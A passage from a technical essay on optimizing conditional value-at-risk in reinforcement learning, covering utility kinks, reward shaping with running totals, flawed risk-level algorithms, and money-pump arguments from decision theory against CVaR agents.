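A change in probabilities alone can move the kink this far. Suppose the chance of getting Z is 30% instead of 50%. The option with Y then has a CVaR of 0.9, the option with X still has 1, and the kink should be at 1. At 40%, the option with Y has a CVaR of 1.2 and the kink should be at 3. The kink moves from 1 to 3 when the chance of Z passes one third. A designer who reused the 30% environment's kink in the 40% one would get the wrong choice.

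### Solving for the kink

The designer therefore has to search for b and the policy together:

max over policies of CVaR_α(G) = max over b, and over policies, of E[u_b(G)].

For each trial value of b, the method finds the best policy for an ordinary concave utility, then picks the b with the highest result. The agent keeps that b for the whole run, which commits it to a plan made at the start.

The order of the search does not matter because both operations are maximizations. This is an advantage over the other common formula for CVaR, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives as the lowest mean under any reweighting that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. Choosing a policy by that formula means maximizing over policies and minimizing over weights. Several published algorithms relied on swapping these two steps, but Hau and colleagues show that the swap can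 change the answer. In their example, the agent has an even chance of receiving 10 or of having to choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The best CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0, from the sure option, but the swap produces 4.

Searching for b can also be difficult because the best expected utility over all policies can have several peaks as b grows, even though each policy's expected utility has only one. Suppose one policy returns 1 for certain and another is a gamble that returns −0.8 with probability 0.25 and 3 otherwise, again with α = 0.5. The best expected utility is 1 at b = 1, falls to 0.4 at b = 1.6, and rises to 1.1 at b = 3. A search that raised b only while the result improved would stop at b = 1 and miss the gamble, which has the higher CVaR.

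Rockafellar and Uryasev avoid this problem in portfolio choice. An investor who splits money between two assets averages their returns, whereas an agent that randomizes between two policies averages their probabilities. With averaged returns, the joint search over the portfolio and b has no false peaks. With a finite sample of scenarios, the search becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. They also show that the portfolio with the best CVaR is the one with the lowest variance, a much older criterion, if returns are normally distributed, the tail is at most half of the distribution, and a required average return binds.

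Setting the kink b too high can do more harm than setting it too low. If b is too low by δ, the selected policy's CVaR is at most δ below the best, but if b is too high by δ, the loss can reach (1/α − 1)δ, which is 19δ at α = 0.05. This is because an agent far below its target treats every outcome as a shortfall and stops distinguishing safe options from risky ones. For example, with α = 0.5 and the kink at 3, a certain return of 1 is worth −1, and a gamble between −4.8 (with probability 0.25) and 3 is worth −0.9. The agent takes the gamble, although the gamble's CVaR is −0.9 and the certain return's is 1.

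### Why randomizing never helps

For a fixed b, E[u_b(G)] is an expected value, so it is linear in the probabilities. CVaR is the maximum of these linear functions over all b, so it is convex in the probabilities. Street gives this derivation.

Suppose an agent tosses a coin before the run to choose between two policies. For each kink, the expected utility of tossing the coin is the average of the two policies' expected utilities. Each policy's own CVaR is calculated at the kink that maximizes its expected utility, but the CVaR of the coin toss is calculated at a single kink for both policies. It is therefore at most the average of the two CVaRs, and the agent would do at least as well by following the policy with the higher CVaR. Hau and colleagues use this property to restrict their search to policies that don't randomize.

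Convexity also explains why a matching utility exists. Because CVaR is convex in the return distribution, some linear function of the distribution equals CVaR at the best available distribution and is no greater than CVaR at any other. Expected utility under u_b* is such a function. Any policy that maximizes it also maximizes CVaR, because the policy's CVaR is at least its expected utility, which is at least the best achievable CVaR. For an objective that rewards randomizing, the curvature is reversed and the linear function lies on or above the objective. A policy could then maximize expected utility and still do poorly on the objective.

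Wakker and Yang (2021) prove that, in rank-dependent utility, the attitude to randomizing is equivalent to the shape of the weighting function w. When w applies to cumulative probability from the worst outcome upwards, randomizing never helps exactly when w is concave. CVaR's w rises steadily and then stays flat, so it is concave and randomizing never helps.

### Other objectives with a matching utility

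The argument works for any objective that is a maximum of expected utilities, whether or not each utility has a single kink. Several risk measures related to CVaR have this form.

The simplest option is Street's blend, λ·CVaR + (1 − λ)·mean. Its matching utility is λu_b(x) + (1 − λ)x. The kink stays at VaR, but the slope above it is 1 − λ instead of zero, so the agent still values gains above the kink. With equal weights and α = 0.05, the slope is 10.5 below the kink and 0.5 above.

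Spectral risk measures generalize CVaR by averaging the quantiles of the return with weights that never increase from the worst quantile to the best. A weighted average of CVaRs at several levels is one example, and its matching utility has one kink for each level. Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² and linear utility gives a smooth example, which values a gamble at the expected result of playing it twice and keeping the worse outcome. If the best policy has a continuous return distribution F, the matching utility has slope 2(1 − F(x)) at x, which falls from 2 at the worst returns to 0 at the best.

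A designer with such an objective has to find an entire function, whereas for CVaR they only have to find one number. Nicole Bäuerle and Alexander Glauner have applied this approach to Markov decision processes. They use an outer search over functions and an inner problem that ordinary methods can solve.

Optimized certainty equivalents, a family that Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle studied, keep the search to one number but allow other shapes. They have the form

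max over b of { b + E[v(G − b)] },

where v is a concave utility with v(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (or, if v has a kink there, slopes on either side of 1). We can read b as an amount that someone spends now against an uncertain income G, leaving G − b for later. Street notes that CVaR is a special case. It comes from a v that is zero for positive amounts and has slope 1/α for negative ones.

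The entropic risk measure is another special case, where v is the exponential utility and the best b is the entropic risk measure itself. It needs only one utility for all problems because shifting an exponential curve along the axis changes only its scale and origin, so every b ranks gambles in the same way. CVaR needs many utilities because shifting the kink changes which returns count as shortfalls, which can change the ranking.

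### VaR and the step utility

VaR also has a matching utility in a given problem, but it is a step function that equals 1 if the return is at least b and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of reaching b. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, explain the connection with a farmer who fears a poor harvest. The farmer can ask how likely the yield is to fall below 2 tons, or what yield to count on with 90% confidence. The answer to the first question is a probability for a fixed yield, while VaR answers the second by giving the yield for a fixed probability.

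With a finite number of possible returns, let b be the highest VaR that any policy achieves. Any policy that maximizes the probability of reaching b also achieves that VaR. The converse is weaker than for CVaR, because a policy has the best VaR as long as its chance of falling below b is under α, even if another policy lowers that chance further and so has a higher expected step utility.

The step utility is not concave, so it does not make an agent risk-averse in general. With the step at 5, a sure return of 4 is worth 0 and an even chance of 5 or −1,000 is worth 0.5, so the agent takes the gamble. Maximizing VaR leads to the same choice at levels above 0.5. At lower levels it leads to the sure return, but VaR still does not depend on how bad the outcomes in the tail are. VaR therefore cannot be replaced by a concave utility in the way that CVaR can.

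### Searching over exponential utilities

A designer can also search over exponential utilities, varying λ instead of b. This simplifies planning, because an exponential agent doesn't need to keep track of the reward it has already collected. In the choice between X and Y, exponential agents with λ above about 0.48 pick X. With the coin toss, those with λ below about 0.48 pick the option with Y. So some exponential utility matches CVaR in each menu, but again none matches it in both.

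The Chernoff bound, a standard bound on tail probabilities, links the two measures. For any λ > 0, the probability that the return G is T or less is at most exp(λT)·E[exp(−λG)]. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for T gives the entropic risk measure plus (1/λ) log α. The highest such value over all λ is the entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR. EVaR never exceeds CVaR, which never exceeds VaR, so a high EVaR guarantees a CVaR at least as high.

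But the policy with the best CVaR may not be best for any exponential utility. Consider three options at α = 0.5:

| Option | CVaR | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A: a sure 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B: 1 or 3 with equal chance | 1 | 2 |
| C: 0 with probability 0.1, otherwise 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Policy C has the best CVaR, and maximizing the kinked utility with b = 2 selects it. An agent with exponential utility picks B when λ is below about 1.2 and A when λ is higher. It never picks C, which has a lower mean than B and a lower minimum than A. Optimizing EVaR selects A, whose CVaR is 0.1 worse than C's.

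Marthe and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds, to a chosen accuracy, every policy that is best for some λ. The designer then computes each policy's CVaR and keeps the policy with the highest, which can beat optimizing EVaR. They tested the method on a shop that can hold 10 units, faces random demand and decides how much to order at each of ten steps. Of the 20 policies the algorithm found, the best had a CVaR of 32.54 at α = 0.05, compared with 32.28 for the policy that optimizes EVaR and 31.45 for the policy with the highest mean. Applying CVaR step by step, as nested measures do, gave 30.00. They report no exact optimum for CVaR in this problem, so it is unknown how far the best policy found falls short of it.

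They do report exact optima for the probability of a very low return, and the best exponential policy is far from optimal by that measure. It earned at most a quarter of the highest mean return in about 13 runs per million, compared with 111 for the policy with the highest mean and 0.6 for the true optimum. The probabilities of earning at most half of the highest mean were 0.33%, 0.57% and 0.08%, in the same order. The true optimum does much better because it adjusts its orders to the profit made so far, which varies considerably between runs.

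In a second test, the agent crossed a grid beside a cliff, with a small chance of stepping in a random direction. The best exponential policy fell off in 3.72% of runs, compared with 4.50% for the policy with the highest mean, and this time it matched the true optimum. Rewards come only from falling or reaching the goal, so the agent has no running total to react to along the way.

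## From a utility of the total return to a reward at each step

Once a designer has found the right kink, CVaR becomes an ordinary concave utility of the total return for that environment. A standard learning algorithm still needs a reward at each step, and unless the designer changes how the state is defined, there is usually no reward function that has the same effect as the utility.

### Only straight-line changes are possible

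Skalse and Abate prove this for smooth utilities. Take two reward functions with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and write G₁(ξ) and G₂(ξ) for their returns on a trajectory ξ, an infinite sequence of states and actions. Suppose that γ is at least 0.5 and that G₁ and G₂ put all trajectories in the same order. Then there are constants a and k > 0 such that

G₁(ξ) = k·G₂(ξ) + a for every trajectory ξ.

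The second return is therefore only a rescaled and shifted version of the first, which leaves an agent's attitude to risk unchanged. So no reward function has a return equal to the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another reward's return, unless that return is the same on every trajectory.

Consider an agent with one state and two actions, which pay 1 and 0, and let γ be 0.5. Its return is 2 if it always takes the paying action, 0 if it never does, and 1 if it does so only on the first step. Suppose the designer wants new rewards that turn each return into its square root, which would be √2, 0 and 1. The first two returns require the new rewards to be about 0.71 and 0. The third return is then 0.71 instead of 1, so no fixed pair of rewards for the two actions gives all three returns.

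The general reason is that a return is linear in the discounted number of times the trajectory uses each state-action pair. If a trajectory switches between two pairs, their discounted counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so using one more and the other less changes both G₁ and G₂ linearly. When γ is at least 0.5, the right pattern of switching can produce any split of this total, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem also holds below 0.5, but they note that discount factors in practice are typically 0.9 or more.

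The theorem as stated doesn't cover the kinked utility, which gives all returns above the kink the same value and so doesn't preserve their order. The straight-line argument still applies. With the kink at 1 and α = 0.5, returns of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −1, 1 and 1, but any per-step reward that matches the utilities for returns of 0 and 2 gives 0 for a return of 1. The same mismatch occurs whenever the kink lies strictly between the lowest and highest returns.

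Exponential utility can't be turned into a reward at each step either, because the exponential of a sum is a product, so each step multiplies the result by a factor instead of adding to it. An algorithm can still plan fairly easily by working backwards through these factors, and the agent doesn't need to know how much it has collected. With discounting, the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, so the agent behaves as if its λ were λγᵗ and becomes less cautious as the run goes on. Its best policy may then depend on the step number, but still not on the running total.

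### What a cautious agent has to remember

For an ordinary reward, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state. A cautious agent may also need to know how much reward it has received so far. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 2 with equal chance. Either way, it then reaches the same state, where it chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. With α = 0.5, its four deterministic policies compare as follows.

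| Choice after receiving 0 | Choice after receiving 2 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | Sure 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 1 |
| Sure 1 | Gamble | 1 |
| Gamble | Sure 1 | 1.5 |

The best policy has a VaR of 3, so the kink belongs at 3. An agent that has 0 falls short of 3 by 2 if it takes the sure 1, and by 1.5 on average if it gambles. An agent that already has 2 reaches 3 if it takes the sure 1, but might miss it if it gambles.

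No reward on the original state singles out this policy. The reward can make the sure 1 better than the gamble, worse or equally good. The best policy is optimal only if they are equally good, and then the other three policies are optimal too. So a suitable reward may not exist even if it only has to single out the best policy, without ranking the rest. Skalse and Abate state that a given set of policies is the optimal set for some reward if and only if we can list acceptable actions for each state so that the set consists of all policies that use only listed actions. The reward can then be 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others. But the designer must already know the best policy to write such a reward.

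Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study related limits within a single known environment. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The task that a designer wants to convey to a learner through this reward may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each kind of task, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

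A risk-averse objective is a ranking of policies. A ranking of trajectories isn't enough to express it, because the utilities x and √x rank individual returns the same way and differ only in how they rank gambles. Abel and colleagues prefer rankings to a single best policy because a task defined only by its best policy doesn't distinguish among the other policies, and those distinctions matter here too. In a grid with a goal and a fire, for example, such a task treats an agent that walks straight into the fire the same as one that stays where it started.

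### When the state already contains the history

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that a particular environment never produces. It has exceptions if we count only the sequences that the environment can produce. In a tree-shaped environment, each state can be reached by only one route, and the run ends when the agent reaches the end of a branch. The final state therefore determines the whole run, so the designer can use any utility of the return as the reward for the last move.

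Skalse and Abate don't think this exception helps much. The designer would have to know the environment in detail to write the reward, whereas reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody knows in such detail. The same reward would also produce different behaviour in another environment. But the exception suggests a fix. The tree works because its states contain the information needed to compute the utility, and for a utility of the return, that information is only the running total.

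### Paying for changes in utility

The repair adds the running total to the state and replaces each reward with the change in utility it causes:

new reward = u(new total) − u(old total).

Summing the new rewards over a run cancels the intermediate terms and leaves u(G) − u(0). Because u(0) is the same for every policy, the expected sum ranks all policies exactly as E[u(G)] does, which satisfies both the stricter requirement and the weaker one.

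With the kink at 3 and α = 0.5, the utility is 3 − 2·max(3 − x, 0). An agent that receives 2, −5 and 4 gets these new rewards:

| Original reward | Total before | Total after | Utility before | Utility after | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| −5 | 2 | −3 | 1 | −9 | −10 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −9 | −1 | 8 |

The new rewards add up to 2, which is u(1) − u(0). All three are twice the originals because the agent stays below its target throughout. If it had started the second step with a total of 10, the same loss of 5 would have left it with 5, still above the target, and the new reward would have been 0. The original state doesn't include the running total, so a reward that depends only on that state can't reproduce this difference.

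A designer could give the whole of u(G) as a reward at the end of the run and nothing before. Rewarding each change in utility is the same scheme with potential-based shaping added, where the potential is the utility of the running total. Potential-based shaping never changes the best policy, so the two schemes have the same best policies, but the step-by-step version gives the learner earlier feedback. The change in attitude to risk comes entirely from replacing G with u(G) in the final reward.

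If the original return is discounted, the running total must be discounted too. A learning algorithm that applies its own discount would then multiply the new reward at step t by γᵗ, discounting it a second time. To avoid this, the designer can divide the new reward by γᵗ, which requires including the step number in the state, or solve the new problem without a discount.

The main drawback is the size of the enlarged state. With rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and no discount, there are only 21 possible totals after ten steps. At γ = 0.9, every sequence of rewards has a different total, so there are 59,049. In practice, the algorithm has to round the total or generalize between nearby values. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. A running total is still far less to remember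 than a whole history, because it compresses the history into one number.

### Searching for the target with a record of the shortfall

CVaR still requires an outer search over the target b. In *Markov decision processes with average-value-at-risk criteria* (2011), Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott combined this search with an enlarged state, so that finding the best policy for a given b becomes an ordinary expected-reward problem.

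It helps to track the amount still missing from the target b instead of the total collected. This amount starts at b and falls by each reward the agent receives. With discounting, it is also divided by γ after every step to keep it in the same units as the next reward. At the end of the run, the agent receives a penalty for whatever is still missing. The target then affects only the starting amount, so one solution that covers every possible amount also covers every target.

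In the example where the agent first receives 0 or 2, the best expected utility is 1 for every b from 1 to 2. It rises to 1.5 at b = 3 and falls to 0.5 at b = 4. The search therefore selects b = 3, and the policy that solves the inner problem for that starting value gambles after a 0 and takes the sure 1 after a 2.

The level α doesn't affect the inner problem, because for a fixed b, the policy that maximizes b − (1/α)·(expected shortfall) is the one with the smallest expected shortfall. Godbout and Durand object that this approach finds a policy for only one starting level. That is true of a learner trained from a single starting value. But if the inner problem has been solved for every starting value, changing α only means repeating the outer search over one number.

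Recent work extends the same idea to more objectives and algorithms. The reduction by Wang and colleagues covers optimized certainty equivalents in general. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Pires and colleagues call the record a stock and combine it with methods that estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean.

### Tracking the risk level instead

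A record of money collected or still missing has no natural bounds, and many researchers thought tracking it took too much computation, so they instead tracked the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that does this in 2015, and others built on it, including to plan how automated vehicles move. The algorithm relies on the swap of maximizing and minimizing that Hau and colleagues found to be invalid, so it can miss the best policy however finely it divides the range of risk levels.

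The idea starts from a correct formula for evaluating a fixed policy. Suppose a run begins with a chance event that leads to one of several branches. The worst α share of all runs may contain most of one branch and little of another. If a share ζ of this tail lies in a branch that has probability p, then the tail makes up the worst αζ/p of that branch. The policy's CVaR is the lowest value of

sum over branches of ζ × (CVaR of the branch at level αζ/p),

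taken over all permitted ways of dividing the tail. To find the best policy, the algorithm inserts a choice into this formula. In each branch, it takes whichever action has the highest CVaR at that branch's level, and only then looks for the worst division. The action can therefore change with the division, whereas a real agent acts before anyone knows which runs will make up its tail.

Hau and colleagues describe a case at α = 0.5 in which the algorithm promises a CVaR of 100 and delivers 0, although 50 is available. The following rewards reproduce those values. The agent has an even chance of receiving 200 or of having to choose between three options:

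| Option | CVaR of the whole run | CVaR of the option alone, at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −600 with probability 0.25, otherwise 600 | 0 | 0 |
| −100 or 200 with equal chance | 50 | −100 |

The third option is best for the run as a whole, but the algorithm never selects it because, at every level from 0 to 1, one of the other two has a higher CVaR on its own. The algorithm picks the sure 0 if the choice gets less than half of the tail, and the large gamble if it gets more than half. The worst division for this switching strategy is an even split, which gives 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100. But the agent has to settle on one of the two options, and both have a CVaR of 0.

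The result can be arbitrarily bad. If the large gamble pays −6,000 or 6,000, with the same probabilities as before, the algorithm still computes a value of 100 and gives the gamble the same value as the sure 0 at level 0.5. But an agent that takes the gamble has a CVaR of −1,350.

Bäuerle and Ott's approach finds the right option here, the small gamble. With the target at 200, the small gamble has an expected shortfall of 150 at the point of choice, compared with 200 for both the sure 0 and the large gamble. As Hau and colleagues point out, their counterexamples don't affect methods that track accumulated reward. The agent can observe the reward it has accumulated so far, whereas the risk level depends on how the rest of the run compares with runs that took the other branch.

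Godbout and Durand trace the failure to this dependence. In the example, the algorithm's strategy takes the sure 0 at levels up to 0.5 and the large gamble above that. The algorithm assigns the choice a level of 0.5, so the agent takes the 0. The worst half of its runs then consists entirely of runs that reached the choice, so the true level there is 1. But at level 1 the strategy would have taken the gamble. No assignment of levels agrees with both the agent's actions and its real tail, so the algorithm's estimate is too high. Godbout and Durand prove that such estimates are never too low and are exact for any policy that ignores the risk level.

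The method was appealing largely because a single solution was supposed to contain the best policy for every starting level. Godbout and Durand show that this can be impossible with any algorithm. In Hau and colleagues' example, the best option is the sure 0 when the starting level α is 0.25, the small gamble when it is 0.5, and the large gamble when it is 0.75. In all three cases, the correct level at the point of choice is 0.5, so a policy that sees only the state and the level would have to take three different actions in the same situation. Godbout and Durand advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each level they care about.

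### When the only reward comes at the end

The difficulty disappears if each run has a single reward, given at the end. The return is then that reward, apart from a fixed discount if all runs have the same length, so u(reward) can replace the original reward at the last step. The agent doesn't need to keep track of its running total because it is zero until then.

Language model training often has this form, since the model writes an answer word by word and a scoring system gives the complete answer a single score. A designer who wants a kinked utility with the kink at 3 and α = 0.5 can replace scores of 5, 3 and 1 with 3, 3 and −1 and leave the rest of the training unchanged. This doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because a model that sees all the text so far is in a tree-shaped environment, where only one sequence of words leads to each text. Some training methods also give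 the model a small penalty at every word, for example for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. If the utility should include those penalties, the designer has to combine them with the final score before transforming it.

Even here, CVaR requires searching for the target at which the utility has its kink, and that target depends on which answers make up the tail. If the tail is the worst 5% of answers across all prompts, one target is enough, but this tail may consist mostly of answers to a few hard prompts. If the designer wants to protect against the worst 5% of answers to each prompt, each prompt needs its own target. In both cases, the designer has to adjust the targets as the model improves.

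## The money-pump argument against CVaR agents

No single utility function ranks gambles as CVaR does, and some decision theorists hold that agents with such rankings are irrational. Their main argument is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew every offer in advance. Gustafsson builds such pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. His pump for the independence axiom works on a CVaR agent, and we can build it from the gambles X, Y and Z.

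### Paying to keep a ticket

In this example, α is 0.5, X returns 1 for certain, Y returns 0 or 3 with equal probability, and Z returns 10 for certain. The agent holds a ticket that pays Y if a coin lands heads and Z if it lands tails. Before the flip, a trader tells the agent about two offers. The agent can pay a fee c before the flip to lock in the ticket, which ends all trading. If it declines and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer to exchange Y for X at no charge.

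After heads, the agent would take X, because X has a CVaR of 1 and Y has a CVaR of 0. So if it declines the lock-in, it can expect to end up with X on heads and Z on tails. That plan has a CVaR of 1. The locked ticket has a CVaR of 1.5 − c, so the agent pays any fee below 0.5. With a fee of 0.4, the three possible plans compare as follows.

| Result | Refuse both offers | Lock in for 0.4 | Decline, then take X |
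|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and Y returns 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Heads, and Y returns 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Tails | 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| CVaR of the plan | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 |

The agent locks the ticket in, although refusing both offers would have left it 0.4 better off whatever happened. The trader collects the fee at no risk, and can charge more if the prizes are larger. If Y returns 0 or 9, for example, the agent still prefers X after heads but pays any fee below 3.5 for the lock-in. For Gustafsson, the size of the fee does not matter, because paying anything for nothing is a sign of irrationality.

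### Looking ahead

A simpler scheme works on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Armstrong (2009) describes it in general terms in the forum post *Money pumping*. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for X on heads and Z on tails, with a CVaR of 1. The trader offers to replace X with Y for 0.4. The agent accepts, because the new ticket has a CVaR of 1.1 after the fee. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers to change Y back into X for 0.9. The agent accepts again, because it values X at 1 more than Y. It now holds X, as it would have without trading, but has paid 1.3. If the coin lands tails, it holds Z and has paid 0.4.

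Armstrong calls this a weak money pump, because the coin has landed in the meantime and the trader needs a new gamble to start again. In a strong pump, the agent returns to where it began, so the trader can repeat the trades until the agent has no money left. That requires cyclic preferences, which a CVaR agent can't have because CVaR gives each gamble a single number.

An agent that looks ahead can avoid the simple scheme. It can work out that after heads it will pay 0.9 to get X back, which would leave it with −0.3 on heads and 9.6 on tails. That gamble has a CVaR of −0.3, so the agent refuses the opening trade.

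But foresight is also why the agent pays for the lock-in. An agent without foresight would see no reason to pay for a ticket it already holds, so it would decline. It would then exchange Y for X if the coin landed heads, and it would lose no money to the trader, although it would end up with a plan it had ranked lower at the start. The agent with foresight knows it would otherwise make this exchange and pays to prevent it. So the usual reply to money pumps, that a sensible agent would see them coming, fails here.

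Self-regulation, a more elaborate kind of foresight that Gustafsson discusses and the philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended, doesn't help either. Under this rule, an agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have picked from the full list of plans. From that list, the CVaR agent would pick refusing both offers, with a CVaR of 1.5. Locking in and declining both lead to something worse, because an agent that declines would then take X. The agent can't avoid both options, so the rule gives no guidance and the agent is left comparing 1.1 with 1.

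### What the argument assumes

The central assumption is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept by turning down every offer. Gustafsson calls this the principle of unexploitability. The CVaR agent gets a bad deal by its own measure, which rates the free ticket above the locked one by exactly the fee. Buchak and others object that the free ticket was never really available, because before the flip the agent had no way to make itself refuse X afterwards. Gustafsson replies that the decision to pay may well be sensible given the agent's preferences, but that the preferences are at fault, because they alone put the free ticket out of reach. The reply seems right about this case, since the trader never forces the agent to take X.

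The agent must also use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account now. For a CVaR agent, this only requires computing two CVaRs, first for the later choice and then for the current one. Critics object that backward induction can require an agent to trust its own rationality even after it has done something irrational. The lock-in pump doesn't require that, because the choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. Suppose that declining the lock-in were rational. The agent would then reach heads without having made a mistake, and would rationally choose X there. Since it could foresee this, declining was worth only 1, while locking in was worth 1.5 − c, so declining was irrational.

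The argument next assumes continuity, meaning that an agent that prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after some small, certain loss. Otherwise, an agent could escape every pump by refusing to pay for anything. CVaR satisfies this assumption because subtracting c from every outcome lowers CVaR by exactly c. Even if the smallest possible payment is 1, the trader can charge that amount with probability q instead of charging a fraction of it with certainty. The ticket's CVaR is then 1.5 − q, so the agent accepts any q below one half.

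The argument also depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. After heads, the 10 is no longer possible, so the agent compares X and Y on their own. If it still counted the 10 that tails would have paid, it would still prefer Y and would have no reason to pay for the lock-in. This assumption matters more than the others for a CVaR agent, because Y was attractive only as part of a gamble that included the 10. A defender of CVaR is also most likely to reject this assumption, by having the agent keep to its original plan.

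Finally, the situation, including the trader's later offer, has to be possible. An agent that could bar the trader for free would do so and keep its ticket. But the argument requires only one possible situation in which barring the trader costs something, as it does here because of the lock-in fee. Gustafsson holds that preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the agent is to meet a trader. He concedes that for some preferences the required sequence of choices may be impossible. This is unlikely to help defend CVaR, since the pump requires only amounts of reward and a coin.

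### Hammond's argument without money

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, credits the structure of the pump to the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, had reached a similar conclusion without any payments. He considers how an agent behaves in decision trees, which diagram choices and chance events in order. He requires the agent to behave in any part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree. He also requires the results it selects to depend only on which results are available, not on the order of the choices and chance events.

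A CVaR agent can't meet both requirements. If it has to choose before the flip what to do on heads, it chooses Y, but if it chooses after heads, it takes X. The two trees offer the same results with the same probabilities and differ only in when the agent chooses. Hammond proved that an agent that meets his requirements must rank gambles in a way that satisfies independence, and that it must maximize expected utility if its behaviour also changes continuously with the probabilities. He later proved that preferences meet a related condition, which he calls prerationality, exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict version of the sure-thing principle.

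The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that arguments of this type combine two standards for acting well on one's preferences. The first judges each choice by the options still open, and the second by the options open at the start. After heads, the CVaR agent should take X by the first standard and keep Y by the second. Thoma doubts that any single view of rationality supports both. Gustafsson replies that the standards never conflict for an expected-utility agent, so when they do conflict, the fault lies in the agent's preferences. This reply is persuasive only to someone who already accepts both standards. The money pump assumes less than Hammond's argument does. It requires only that the agent avoid paying for what it could have had for free, not that it achieve its best initial plan in every tree.

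### Ties, and gains that CVaR ignores

The lock-in pump works on full reversals, where the agent prefers X to Y but prefers Y once the coin is involved. But an agent also violates independence if it strictly prefers X to Y and is indifferent between the tickets.

Gustafsson uses an invented theory to show that forbidding reversals is not enough to guarantee that an agent maximizes expected utility. In this theory, outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a gamble's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that follows the theory has complete, transitive and continuous preferences and never reverses them. However, it prefers a good outcome to a neutral one but is indifferent between a coin flip that gives a good or cancelling outcome and one that gives a neutral or cancelling outcome, because both gambles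 have a value of zero. An expected-utility agent would prefer the first coin flip.

CVaR also produces such ties, for example when tails brings a loss of 10. To exploit a tie, Gustafsson needs a further assumption called strict stochastic dominance. In the form he uses, making one possible result of a gamble worse, while leaving the rest alone, always makes the gamble worse. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the two tickets that lose 10 on tails. We lower X from 1 to 0.9, a small enough change that the agent still prefers it to Y. By dominance, a ticket for 0.9 or −10 is worse than one for 1 or −10, so it is also worse than the ticket with Y. The agent now prefers X to Y but prefers the ticket with Y to the ticket with X, and the trader can exploit this reversal with a lock-in offer as before.

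The derivation fails for CVaR at the dominance step. Lowering the payoff of 1 to 0.9 leaves the CVaR at −10, because the loss already takes up the worst half of the distribution. So CVaR avoids this particular argument only by violating dominance. Even Buchak, who defends violations of independence, accepts dominance.

This defence is awkward. An agent that ignores all gains above its quantile would trade a 50% chance of a million and a 50% chance of nothing for a sure 0.01. The trade isn't a money pump, because the agent comes out slightly ahead whenever the gamble would have paid nothing, but few designers would want an agent that accepts it. CVaR does satisfy a weaker form of dominance that covers only cases where every outcome gets worse, because the average of the worst half must then fall.

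Adding some weight on the mean restores strict dominance, but it doesn't stop the pump. With equal weights on CVaR and the mean, the agent still chooses Y before the flip and switches to X after heads. It pays any lock-in fee below 0.375, compared with 0.5 for CVaR alone.

The repair even creates a new money pump. Suppose tails brings a loss of 10. Under the equal blend, the ticket is worth −7.125 with Y and −7.25 with X. An agent using CVaR alone is indifferent between the two tickets, but the blended agent prefers Y with the coin and X without it, so it pays up to 0.125 to lock in the ticket with Y.

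Reducing the weight on CVaR makes the pump less profitable but doesn't remove it unless the weight is zero. If the agent puts weight λ on CVaR and 1 − λ on the mean, the trader can use a version of Y that returns either 0 or a prize between 2 and 2/(1 − λ). For example, with λ = 0.1 and a prize of 2.1, the agent values X at 1 and Y at 0.945 after heads, so it would take X. Yet if tails returns 10, the agent will pay up to about 0.03 before the flip to lock in Y. The range of prizes that work narrows as λ falls and disappears only at λ = 0, when the agent maximizes the mean.

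### A pump for Allais's choices

In Allais's example, most people prefer a sure million to lottery A, which gives a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer lottery C, a 10% chance of 5 million, to lottery D, an 11% chance of 1 million. The lock-in pump doesn't work here because it requires a preference between the parts on which the lotteries differ, and these choices don't commit anyone to such a preference. Gustafsson therefore uses his Constant-Outcomes Money Pump, which adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

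The agent holds a ticket that pays lottery A on heads and lottery D on tails. After the flip, the trader will offer to exchange A for the sure million, or D for C, in either case for a fee. An agent with the popular preferences would accept if the fee is small enough. But with or without the exchanges, the ticket gives a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 1 million and a 5% chance of 5 million. Before the flip, then, the exchanges only add a fee, so the agent pays a smaller fee to rule them out, even though it could have kept the original ticket for free.

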